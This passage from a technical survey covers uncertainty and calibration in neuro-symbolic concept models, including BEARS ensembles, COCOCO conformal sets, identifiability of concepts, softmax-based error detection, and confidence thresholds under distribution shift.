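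They assume that each input has one correct set of concepts and that each set of concepts has one correct label. They prove that any network with perfect labels is then a mixture of fixed readings, each of which also gives perfect labels. For example, a system could give the intended and the swapped readings a weight of one half each. In front of a pedestrian, it would give a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only", but it would still stop with probability 1, because both combinations require stopping. Mixing readings creates doubt only where they disagree, so the system would be certain on a clear road, where the two readings agree.

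One of their test datasets, MNIST-Half, is small enough to show every reading. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums, which are always 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 or 2 + 4 = 6. If the same network reads both digits and can output only 0 to 4, three readings fit all four sums:

| Image | Intended | Shortcut A | Shortcut B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
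| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | certain |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | certain |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | one third each |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one third each |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | one third each |

Although an image of a 1 is always labeled correctly, an output of 1 can be wrong because shortcut B also labels 3s as 1s. Only an output of 0 is always correct.

A single network that treats the concepts as independent can't represent an even split between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", for the same reason as with the two lamps of the traffic light. The car would fail to stop a quarter of the time. BEARS therefore trains several networks, one after another, and averages their probabilities for whole combinations of concepts. Network number $t$ maximises

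$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct label. The term with KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's concepts are from the ensemble's average. It is 0 if a second network agrees with the first, and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if both are certain of different concepts. The entropy $H$ rewards uncertainty within the network itself. The designer sets the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. If they are too small, the networks tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the labels suffer.

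In theory the ensemble may need as many networks as there are readings. Marconato and colleagues used five for most tasks, and 20 for BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and an astronomical number of shortcuts. They applied BEARS to DeepProbLog and to two other systems. Semantic Loss adds a training penalty for concepts that contradict the label, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. MNIST-Even-Odd is another set of digit sums, which leaves every digit ambiguous. The new pairs in the last two columns are combinations of digits that the networks had not seen in training:

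| Dataset | System | Concept ECE | With BEARS | Concept ECE, new pairs | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | DeepProbLog | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | Semantic Loss | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
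| MNIST-Even-Odd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.58 | – | – |

Before BEARS, DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half got 98 percent of the sums right but only 43 percent of the digits. Its ECE for the sums was 0.02, so a designer who checked only the final answers would have judged the system accurate and well calibrated. On new pairs of the same digits, it got 6 percent of the sums right.

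BEARS hardly changed the accuracy of the concepts on MNIST-Half, but it lowered the networks' confidence in them where it should have. The ensemble was uncertain about every digit except 0. Ordinary methods for reducing overconfidence did much less. An ordinary ensemble, whose networks are not trained to disagree about concepts while respecting the rules, lowered DeepProbLog's concept ECE only from 0.69 to 0.64.

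The absolute ECE values need some caution, because starting values of around 0.7 are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. A network that is certain of everything and right 43 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.57. Calibration also remained very poor on BDD-OIA, the only real photographs in the study, where the average ECE across all 21 concepts was still 0.58. Marconato and colleagues report that the ECE fell much lower for groups that together cover the same 21 concepts, to 0.14 for going forward or stopping, 0.10 for turning right and 0.02 for turning left. The group figures probably pool the concepts, which would let overconfidence in one offset underconfidence in another.

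A gate could also cause the wrong action even with the improved confidence. In front of a pedestrian, an ensemble that is evenly split between the intended and swapped readings gives 0.5 to `red_light` and 0.5 to `pedestrian`. A gate at 0.9 withholds both. If the program makes the car go unless there is evidence of a red light or a pedestrian, the car will go, although every network in the ensemble would have stopped it. The ensemble is uncertain only about which of the two concepts is present, so the reasoner needs the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts to reach the right conclusion.

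The uncertainty is perhaps more useful for deciding which concepts to label. In the Kandinsky task, a system sees two images of coloured shapes that share a pattern, such as "all the same colour", and must decide whether a third image fits. The rules never depend on which colour is which, so a network can swap colours, or even swap colours with shapes, and still answer correctly. Marconato and colleagues started DeepProbLog with ten labelled red squares, then repeatedly requested labels for the ten objects whose concepts had the highest entropy. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90 percent after 50 queries. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent, and choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

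BEARS can reveal an ambiguity only if its networks learn different meanings for the same concepts. If all five learn the same shortcut, their averaged prediction is as confident as that of any one network. Training also takes longer with each extra network.

### A set of candidates with a guarantee

Another approach makes no assumption that the network's probabilities are meaningful. In Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, the system outputs a set of candidates that contains the truth with a probability chosen in advance. Their method, COCOCO, builds on conformal prediction, which works as follows for a single concept:

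1. Collect $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each, calculate a score that is high when the network gave the true value a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
3. For a new input, include every value whose score is no higher than the threshold.

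With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all 100 are equally likely to have come in any order, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The set therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. This argument works for any network, however badly calibrated.

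If a network has swapped red lights and pedestrians, it will often give the true value of `red_light` a probability of around 0.001. If this happens in more than a tenth of the calibration scenes, the threshold will be about 0.999, and almost every conformal prediction set will contain both "red light" and "no red light", which shows that the output is uninformative even where the network was confidently wrong.

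Most conclusions depend on several concepts. COCOCO builds a set for each one and then forms every combination of their members. The combined error rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, so ten concepts with an error rate of 1 percent each give a set of combinations that contains the truth at least 90 percent of the time. At a 1 percent error rate, each concept needs at least 99 labelled examples, because with fewer, the position used in step 2 would be past the end of the list. The number of combinations can also become very large.

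The system builds a set of labels in the same way, and then uses the rules to remove candidates from both sets. If $\Gamma$ is the set of concept combinations, $\Upsilon$ is the set of labels and $g$ derives a label from a combination, the revised sets are

$$\Gamma' = \Gamma \cap g^{-1}(\Upsilon), \qquad \Upsilon' = \Upsilon \cap g(\Gamma)$$

Suppose the task is to add two digits. The set for the first digit is {3, 8}, the set for the second is {2}, and the set of possible sums is {10, 11}. COCOCO removes the combination of 3 and 2 because its sum, 5, is not in the set of possible sums. No combination gives 11, so COCOCO removes 11 too. This leaves 8 and 2, with a sum of 10. One pass is always enough, because every label that remains is produced by a combination that also remains.

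The revised sets can miss the truth only if one of the original sets missed it. If each original set has an error rate of 10 percent, the revised sets contain the truth at least 80 percent of the time. This guarantee holds only if the true concepts lead to the true label under the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a case where they don't always do so, using RIVAL-10, a set of images in which dogs have the same attributes as horses, and cars the same as trucks, so the rules can't tell them apart. The rules recover the right label from the right concepts only 80 percent of the time, which lowers the guarantee for labels to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62 percent. In practice, the revised label sets contained the right label 89 percent of the time.

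They ran experiments on eight image and text datasets, with a target of 90 percent for each original set. These are the results for four of them with DeepProbLog, where coverage is the share of test inputs whose set contains the truth:

| Dataset | Top combination correct (%) | Combinations before revision: number / coverage (%) | Combinations after revision: number / coverage (%) | Labels after revision: number / coverage (%) |
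|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47 | 5.30 / 91 | 2.90 / 83 | 1.60 / 88 |
| RIVAL-10 | 43 | 6.33 / 92 | 5.85 / 84 | 1.20 / 89 |
| Restaurant reviews | 18 | 75.06 / 90 | 53.49 / 83 | 2.31 / 87 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 13 | 100 / 100 | 12.13 / 90 | 1.55 / 90 |

The chest X-ray result is the most encouraging. A doctor who sees about three combinations of symptoms has a much better chance of seeing the right one than a doctor who sees only the most probable. A variant of the method lets the designer limit the size of the sets instead of the error rate. With at most two labels and five combinations for each X-ray, the sets included the right label 91 percent of the time and the right concepts 89 percent of the time. The sets for the restaurant reviews averaged 53 combinations, which is too many for most purposes.

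MNIST-Even-Odd is the only one of the four datasets where the network had to learn its concepts from the labels alone. Before revision, the set contained all 100 pairs of digits, so the network's digit outputs had ruled out nothing. Revision reduced the set to 12 pairs, but the digit outputs contributed nothing to this reduction, because the set still contained every pair that adds up to a likely sum. The sums in the dataset are 6, 10 and 12, which 7, 9 and 7 pairs of digits can produce, so an average of 1.55 possible sums corresponds to about 12 pairs.

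COCOCO also needs the concept labels whose absence allowed the shortcut. With a hundred labelled scenes, a designer could compare the labels with the network's outputs and notice that it had swapped pedestrians and red lights. The guarantee is still useful for concepts the network usually gets right, as long as new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. If the designer calibrates on daytime roads and the car drives at night, the guarantee no longer holds.

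### When the answers determine the concepts

Final answers are sometimes enough to determine the concepts. The central theorem of *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which every system that fits the data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. As in the argument for BEARS, each input must determine its concepts and the concepts must determine the label. The reasoner must also never make a label more probable by spreading probability over concept combinations that lead to different labels. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If the designer can then show that only the intended fixed reading fits the training data, mixtures of readings are ruled out too. When the system also learns the rules, it may still rename or reorder the concepts, provided that the rules compensate.

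Their experiments show how much the task matters. They gave DeepProbLog the correct rules for three tasks and no concept labels:

| Task | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Class of a CLEVR scene | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The sum determines the digits if the same network reads both digits and the training data are varied enough. Pairs of identical digits are especially informative, because the sums from 0 + 0 through 9 + 9 are all different. Knowing only whether the sum is odd or even is much less informative, since a network could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still always be right about whether the sum is odd or even.

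A designer can use this analysis to remove shortcuts before training. In MNIST-Half, adding examples of 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data would be enough, because the network would have to read 2s correctly and the other sums would then determine 3 and 4. Restricting the network can also remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues (2026) consider a task in which the label shows whether two bits differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 for both bits.

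A second task with different rules can do the same for the car. Suppose that in an emergency the car should go exactly when there is no pedestrian, and that the network reads the scene the same way in an emergency as otherwise. The emergency labels then determine `pedestrian`, and the ordinary labels determine `red_light` whenever there is no pedestrian. Only three of the 26 shortcuts remain, and their only errors are in `red_light` when a pedestrian is present.

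The strongest reply to this objection is that the ambiguity doesn't arise in many systems, because their networks learn from labelled features. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) agree that labels for all the concepts rule out the wrong readings. Cunnington and colleagues' card network and Eiter and colleagues' CLEVR detector learned from such labels. In systems like these, low confidence usually just means that a card is hard to read, so a gate based on confidence at least measures the right kind of doubt. The objection has most force against systems like DeepProbLog when they learn from final answers alone.

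Labelling the features can still leave the rules ambiguous if the system has to learn those too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, leaving out all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The network was given no rules and had to learn how to derive answers from digits. With labels for every digit, its F1 score was 0.97 on familiar kinds of pair but 0.40 on the missing kind. The score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 when they also trained the part that derives the answer on true digits paired with their answers. A rule learner can have the same problem even if every fact it receives is correct, because if two features always occur together in its examples, a rule based on the wrong one fits just as well.

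## How well softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions

When a network has learned its features from labelled examples, whether a gate can work depends on how often the network is confident and wrong, which experiments can measure. On inputs that resemble the training data, softmax confidence is usually higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, even in networks whose probabilities are inaccurate.

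### Ranking on familiar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the standard that later scores have tried to beat. They trained ordinary networks on images and text, and checked whether the largest softmax probability was higher when the network was right. These are some of their results:

| Task | Error rate (%) | AUROC | Mean confidence when wrong |
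|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Ranking predictions by softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect ones far better than chance in every row, but the errors still have high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the last column as evidence that softmax probabilities are misleading when read directly. High confidence on errors doesn't prove poor calibration, since even a calibrated network gets a tenth of its predictions at 0.9 confidence wrong. But a gate at 0.5 would have let through most of the digit network's errors, so a designer can't treat a confidence of 0.86 as safe.

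Because errors are rare, a gate can withhold mostly correct features even when the AUROC is high. Suppose someone checks the CIFAR-10 predictions from least to most confident and, at each error, records the share of predictions checked so far that were wrong. Those shares average about 43 percent. That is much better than the 5 percent from checking at random, but by that average, more than half of the features a gate withheld would have been right.

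Researchers have since proposed many other scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared them with softmax on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and slides of tissue from cancer patients. None of them beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. One baseline averaged the softmax output over 50 runs with random units switched off, and this averaging often improved results a little.

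Some specialised scores did much better on one dataset and much worse on another. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. It halved the average error rate among accepted predictions (the area under the risk-coverage curve) on the tissue slides, from 1.0 to 0.5 percent, but more than doubled it on the wildlife photographs, from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. A designer with labelled data from the intended application could reasonably test such a score, but results from other datasets give little reason to adopt one.

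Better networks have helped gates mostly by making fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an older convolutional network. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.90 against 0.87, but the average error rate among accepted predictions fell from 7.7 to 1.4 percent.

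Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort the ranking of predictions by confidence. In the usual 32-bit format, a softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17, so all such predictions are tied. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82 percent of the transformer's predictions and reduced its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. In 16-bit format, which saves memory, the AUROC fell to 0.69. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. This is one of the simplest ways to improve a gate, but the problem is easy to miss because accuracy doesn't change.

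### What softmax leaves out

Softmax confidence can also be compared with a perfect score, which would rank every correct prediction above every incorrect one. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time, a perfect score could accept 80 percent of the inputs without an error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real classifiers fall short of this. Part of the gap is unavoidable because some inputs are too ambiguous for any score to predict whether the network will be right. The rest comes from limits of the network, poor ranking and too little data.

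On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left this gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most, because averaging changes the order of the predictions. Some recalibration methods can make a gate worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in a range with a single value, so predictions with different original scores can become tied. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it gave one 110-layer network an ECE of 0.6 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 percent for temperature scaling, so a designer choosing between the two by ECE alone would have picked histogram binning despite its loss of ranking information.

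Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict a classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost no advantage over softmax confidence as training went on, which suggests that the confidence already contained most of the useful information. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, the advantage grew substantially. The features therefore sometimes contain evidence of an error that is missing from the confidence, particularly when the classifier must distinguish many similar classes.

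Studies from late 2026 suggest that this evidence is hard to extract. Gogulapati combined softmax confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images. The distance was somewhat useful by itself, but adding it to softmax confidence made error detection worse. Ranking predictions by entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes, gave almost the same order as ranking them by their largest probability.

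*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. Most distance measures describe how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the softmax confidence already captures. An image can also be unusual in ways that the last layer ignores, and these barely affect the confidence. Shin and Kim's detector looks for such images by checking whether the information the other measures leave out is typical of the predicted class. The detector helped most where softmax confidence ranked predictions poorly, and Shin and Kim could predict its benefit from how well softmax ranked predictions on clean validation data. A designer can therefore measure the AUROC of softmax confidence first and look for an alternative to softmax confidence only if the AUROC is low.

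*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones computed from the logits. This has changed little in ten years, and it weakens the case for replacing softmax confidence if the only aim is to catch errors on familiar inputs.

### Calibration on familiar inputs

The results on calibration are more mixed. Guo and colleagues found that most of their networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4 and 10 percent before any correction, on text as well as images. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 9.2 to 1.9 percent for bird species but only from 8.0 to 4.1 percent for newsgroup posts. On two datasets, ECE was below 1 percent without correction, but the networks' error rates were only 2 and 3 percent. A very accurate network can have a low ECE even when its confidence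 gives no information about which predictions are correct, so ECE means little without the error rate.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newer designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues had seen calibration get worse as networks grew. Minderer and colleagues saw a slight trend that way within most families, but the differences between families were larger.

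More training data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspect that the network's design matters more, but they did not isolate the part responsible.

The number of bins can reverse comparisons like these, because using many bins inflates the ECE most for less accurate networks. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks in one family looked better or worse calibrated depending only on the number of bins.

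They also compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one. The first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. When the system could withhold up to 70 percent of its predictions, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every abstention penalty they tried. This is good evidence for choosing the more accurate network when the system uses the score to decide which predictions to withhold. The evidence is weaker for probabilistic inference, where the reasoner uses the probabilities themselves.

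Image classifiers can still be overconfident. Gogulapati's ten-class classifier had an average confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images but was right on only 92.4 percent of them. At that confidence, one would expect 19 errors, but it made 76. Accuracy also varied by class. The classifier recognised 97 percent of the cars but only 84 percent of the cats, which it often labelled as dogs.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

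Unlike an image classifier, an object detector must locate objects as well as label them. If it misses an object, there is no prediction to score, so the AUROC of its detections leaves out one of its most important errors. As in the card game, the missing fact can then lead the logic program to a false conclusion.

In the CLEVR experiments, raising the weakest detector's threshold on box scores from 0.25 to 0.50 removed about 12 false detections and 27 correct ones for every 100 real objects. The score partly separated correct detections from false ones, since about 31 percent of the removed detections were wrong, compared with 3 percent of those that remained. But a designer who looked only at the remaining detections would not know that the threshold had discarded more than a third of the correctly detected objects. The box score is also not a softmax probability over classes.

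Vision-language models let a designer define features by naming them. CLIP, for example, compares an image with a list of class names and applies softmax to the similarity scores. Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet, even though it had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

The confidence of such a model depends on which names are in the list. In the card example, the logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave the ten of hearts a confidence of 0.844. If the designer adds a second name for the same card, with the same logit of 4, the confidence of each name is only 0.458, even though the model and the picture are the same and the evidence for the card is no weaker. A designer who changes the vocabulary should therefore check the calibration again and choose a new threshold.

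Many newer vision-language models write their answers as text. Their softmax assigns probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words, and several wordings can express the same fact. A probability of 0.9 for the word "red" is therefore not equivalent to a classifier's probability of 0.9 for red among eight colours, and results for ordinary classifiers may not apply to it.

Other systems combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) found that combining inputs was much more likely to lower confidence for misclassified examples than for correctly classified ones. This drop could be a useful warning, but a gate that uses only the final score would miss it.

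### Corrupted, unknown and adversarial inputs

The good results above are for inputs that resemble the training data. Other inputs affect the score in different ways:

| Type of input | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Often overconfident, but easy to improve with labelled data | Usually good, with an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Corrupted, such as blurred | Gets worse with severity, even after temperature scaling | Gets worse with severity |
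| From an unknown class | Always overconfident, because no available answer is right | Usually below familiar inputs, but with a large overlap |
| Adversarial | An attacker can raise confidence in a wrong answer | Can put wrong answers above right ones |

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the best-known study of corrupted inputs. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity, for a total of 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. Each cell below gives the ECE that a quarter, half and three quarters of these versions stayed below:

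| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less under heavy corruption. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the ECE was above 0.18 even after the correction. On a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Averaging several networks worked most reliably for images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining different networks rather than from size.

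Minderer and colleagues found that newer networks, specifically vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, lose calibration more slowly than older ones on corrupted ImageNet pictures. In most families, the larger networks stayed better calibrated than the smaller ones. The networks' accuracy fell much more than their calibration did, so blurring a picture may mainly cause more errors rather than make their probabilities misleading.

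Lower accuracy and poorer ranking both let more errors through a gate. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average error rate among predictions accepted by softmax confidence was 0.6 percent for Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network and 0.1 percent for their vision transformer. On corrupted images, it rose to 9.3 and 1.0 percent. These figures combine the two effects, but Rabanser and Papernot's comparison with a perfect score takes accuracy into account. The gap they measured still grew as corruption increased, and it was also larger on tissue images from a different hospital, so the ranking itself gets worse.

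Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on inputs from unknown classes, using pictures of printed letters. Its average confidence was 0.92 on the letters and 0.91 on random noise. Confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the AUROC for separating them from the other inputs was still 0.85 for letters and 0.90 for noise. A gate would need a threshold well above 0.9 to use this difference.

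The ranking was worse when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. For a network that sorted newsgroup posts into 15 subjects, the AUROC for detecting posts on five other subjects was 0.75. Ovadia and colleagues tried a harder case, training networks on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and testing them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

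A softmax gate can have a high AUROC and still accept many out-of-distribution images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports tests in which a gate that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution images also accepted 34.7 percent of out-of-distribution ones. The paper's proposed method, which uses temperature scaling and slightly alters each image before classifying it, reduced this to 4.3 percent.

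Unknown classes are also the main exception to Jaeger and colleagues' finding that softmax is hard to beat, but methods that do better on them can do worse on other images. One such method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each known class, taking into account how much the features normally vary. When Jaeger and colleagues withheld four of the ten digits in a set of house numbers from training and then tested on them, using this distance instead of softmax confidence reduced the transformer's average error rate among accepted predictions from 14.7 to 12.4 percent. On familiar house numbers, it increased the rate from 0.40 to 0.52 percent, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 6.9 to 8.3 percent. A designer who expects both foreign objects and blurred familiar ones may therefore need one score to check whether an input belongs to any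 known class, and softmax confidence to filter the inputs that do.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether scores meant for different kinds of uncertainty actually detect those kinds. In theory, disagreement between the 50 runs with random units switched off should be best at detecting unknown classes, because it measures what the network has not learned. It was not consistently better than the other scores at this, so a score does not necessarily detect the kind of uncertainty it is named for.

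Adversarial inputs are the worst case, because an attacker chooses them to defeat the network. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. An attacker might change each one by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favours a wrong class. If each value has an average effect of 0.05 per unit on the wrong logit minus the right one, the total change is 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 4.6. That moves the difference from −2 to 2.6, and with two classes the confidence in the wrong one rises from 0.12 to 0.93. Real networks are not linear, but an attacker can estimate which way to change each value and repeat this in small steps.

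Raising the confidence threshold is a poor defence against adversarial inputs, since an attacker can keep altering the input until the confidence passes it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* lists such inputs among the cases where confidence can mislead. Benchmarks of corrupted images reveal little about this risk, because blur and noise don't adapt to the network. ImageNet-A, one of Minderer and colleagues' test sets, contains unaltered photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong, so it tests hard images rather than deliberate attacks.

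### Good calibration and bad reasons

A network can also be accurate and well calibrated on familiar inputs because it relies on clues that won't always be there. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz looked for this in five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on eight text classification tasks. They identified the three words or word parts that most influenced each prediction. If any of these was also among the 5 percent most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset, they counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut.

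On AG News, where the models sort news stories by topic, all five had an ECE of 0.01, and between 92 and 97 percent of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition. Words such as "President" and "Minister" often appear in world news, and the models sometimes misclassified other stories that contained them. A model can rely on such shortcuts and still be well calibrated. Suppose 95 percent of the stories containing "Minister" are world news. A model that relies only on this word and assigns those stories to world news with 0.95 confidence is perfectly calibrated on them. On an archive of stories about sports ministers, its confidence stays at 0.95 but most of its answers are wrong.

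Under this broad definition, "awesome" is a shortcut in a positive review, even though it is good evidence that the review is positive. The 92 to 97 percent is therefore better read as the share of predictions that depend on telltale words than as the share made for bad reasons.

Bihani and Rayz make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results support it only weakly. In question classification, BERT relied on shortcuts most often of the five models and had by far the worst ECE, at 0.39. In detecting hateful posts, more than 91 percent of every model's predictions relied on shortcuts, and the ECEs were between 0.36 and 0.48. The study does show that a model can have a low ECE on a test set and still rely heavily on shortcuts.

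The same can happen with a visual feature. If almost every zebra crossing in the training pictures has a pedestrian on it, a network can learn to detect the crossing instead of the pedestrian. Its `pedestrian` output may be accurate and calibrated on those streets, and a gate will pass it. Labeling pedestrians doesn't prevent this if the two nearly always occur together. A designer can check for this by testing on pictures that show one without the other, such as empty crossings and pedestrians on country roads.

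### What a threshold tuned on validation data guarantees

A designer with labelled validation data can pick the lowest threshold at which the accepted predictions have an acceptable error rate. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does require enough examples. If 300 accepted predictions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best increases the risk of choosing one that did well by chance.

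Jaeger and colleagues tested a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that allows for this. It accepts as many predictions as possible subject to

$$P(R > r^*) < \delta$$

where $R$ is the true error rate among accepted predictions, $r^*$ is the highest rate the designer will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With $r^*$ set to 15 percent on CIFAR-100, the thresholds worked reliably on new images of the same kind. On corrupted images, the error rate began to exceed the limit, and a smaller $\delta$ only delayed this. The experiment used ConfidNet's score instead of softmax, but the guarantee depends on the new data resembling the old, so softmax would have the same weakness.

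A threshold can fail under shift even if the score separates right from wrong predictions just as well as before. Suppose a gate accepts 90 percent of a network's right predictions and 30 percent of its wrong ones:

| | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 95% | 70% |
| Right predictions accepted | 85.5% | 63% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 1.5% | 9% |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 1.7% | 12.5% |

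The gate still catches 70 percent of the errors, but there are six times as many. If the ranking also gets worse, as it did in the experiments with corrupted images, the error rate will be even higher.

The guarantee is also an average over all the predictions the gate accepts. If 20 of 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong, the overall error rate is 2 percent. But if 12 of those errors are among 100 predictions of "cat", the error rate for "cat" predictions is 12 percent, and a rule that concerns only cats will receive wrong facts six times as often as the designer expects. Gogulapati's results suggest that this is a realistic worry, so a designer should check the error rate for each feature that an important rule uses.

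A confidence threshold chosen for one network is a poor guide to the threshold another needs. *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network* (Taha, Hennig and Knoth, 2022) compares a text model and an image model that had the same F1 score of 0.92. Letting through only a tenth of each model's errors required a threshold of 0.99 for the text model and 0.78 for the image model. The confidence score was based on the difference between the two largest logits, but softmax thresholds can vary between networks for similar reasons. Replacing a feature extractor with a more accurate one therefore means choosing the threshold again.

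Taha and colleagues also describe a given model's threshold as independent of the data, because it stayed the same when they recalculated it on random samples of the test set. This shows only that the threshold is stable across data from the same source.

A designer can get a partial warning without new labels by monitoring the share of predictions the gate accepts. In the example above, the share falls from 87 to 72 percent when the inputs change, which would be easy to notice over a few hundred predictions. The warning fails when the new inputs get high confidence, as the printed letters did from the digit network. Detecting that requires labeling a sample of the accepted predictions and counting the errors.

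## Whether confidence weights improve the rules a symbolic learner finds

Confidence could help a rule learner even where it is too unreliable for a gate, which judges each prediction separately. A rule learner compares many examples, so it can tolerate wrong facts as long as the errors don't all support the same wrong rule. Correct examples therefore only have to receive more weight than wrong ones on average.

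The group behind the card game ran the most direct test. *NSL* (Cunnington, Russo and colleagues, 2021) described a first version that used pictures of digits. Cunnington and colleagues then extended it to four tasks as FFNSL (Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner). They found that softmax weights helped in some tasks and made no difference in others, depending mostly on whether the network was less confident when it was wrong.

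### From a confidence to a weight

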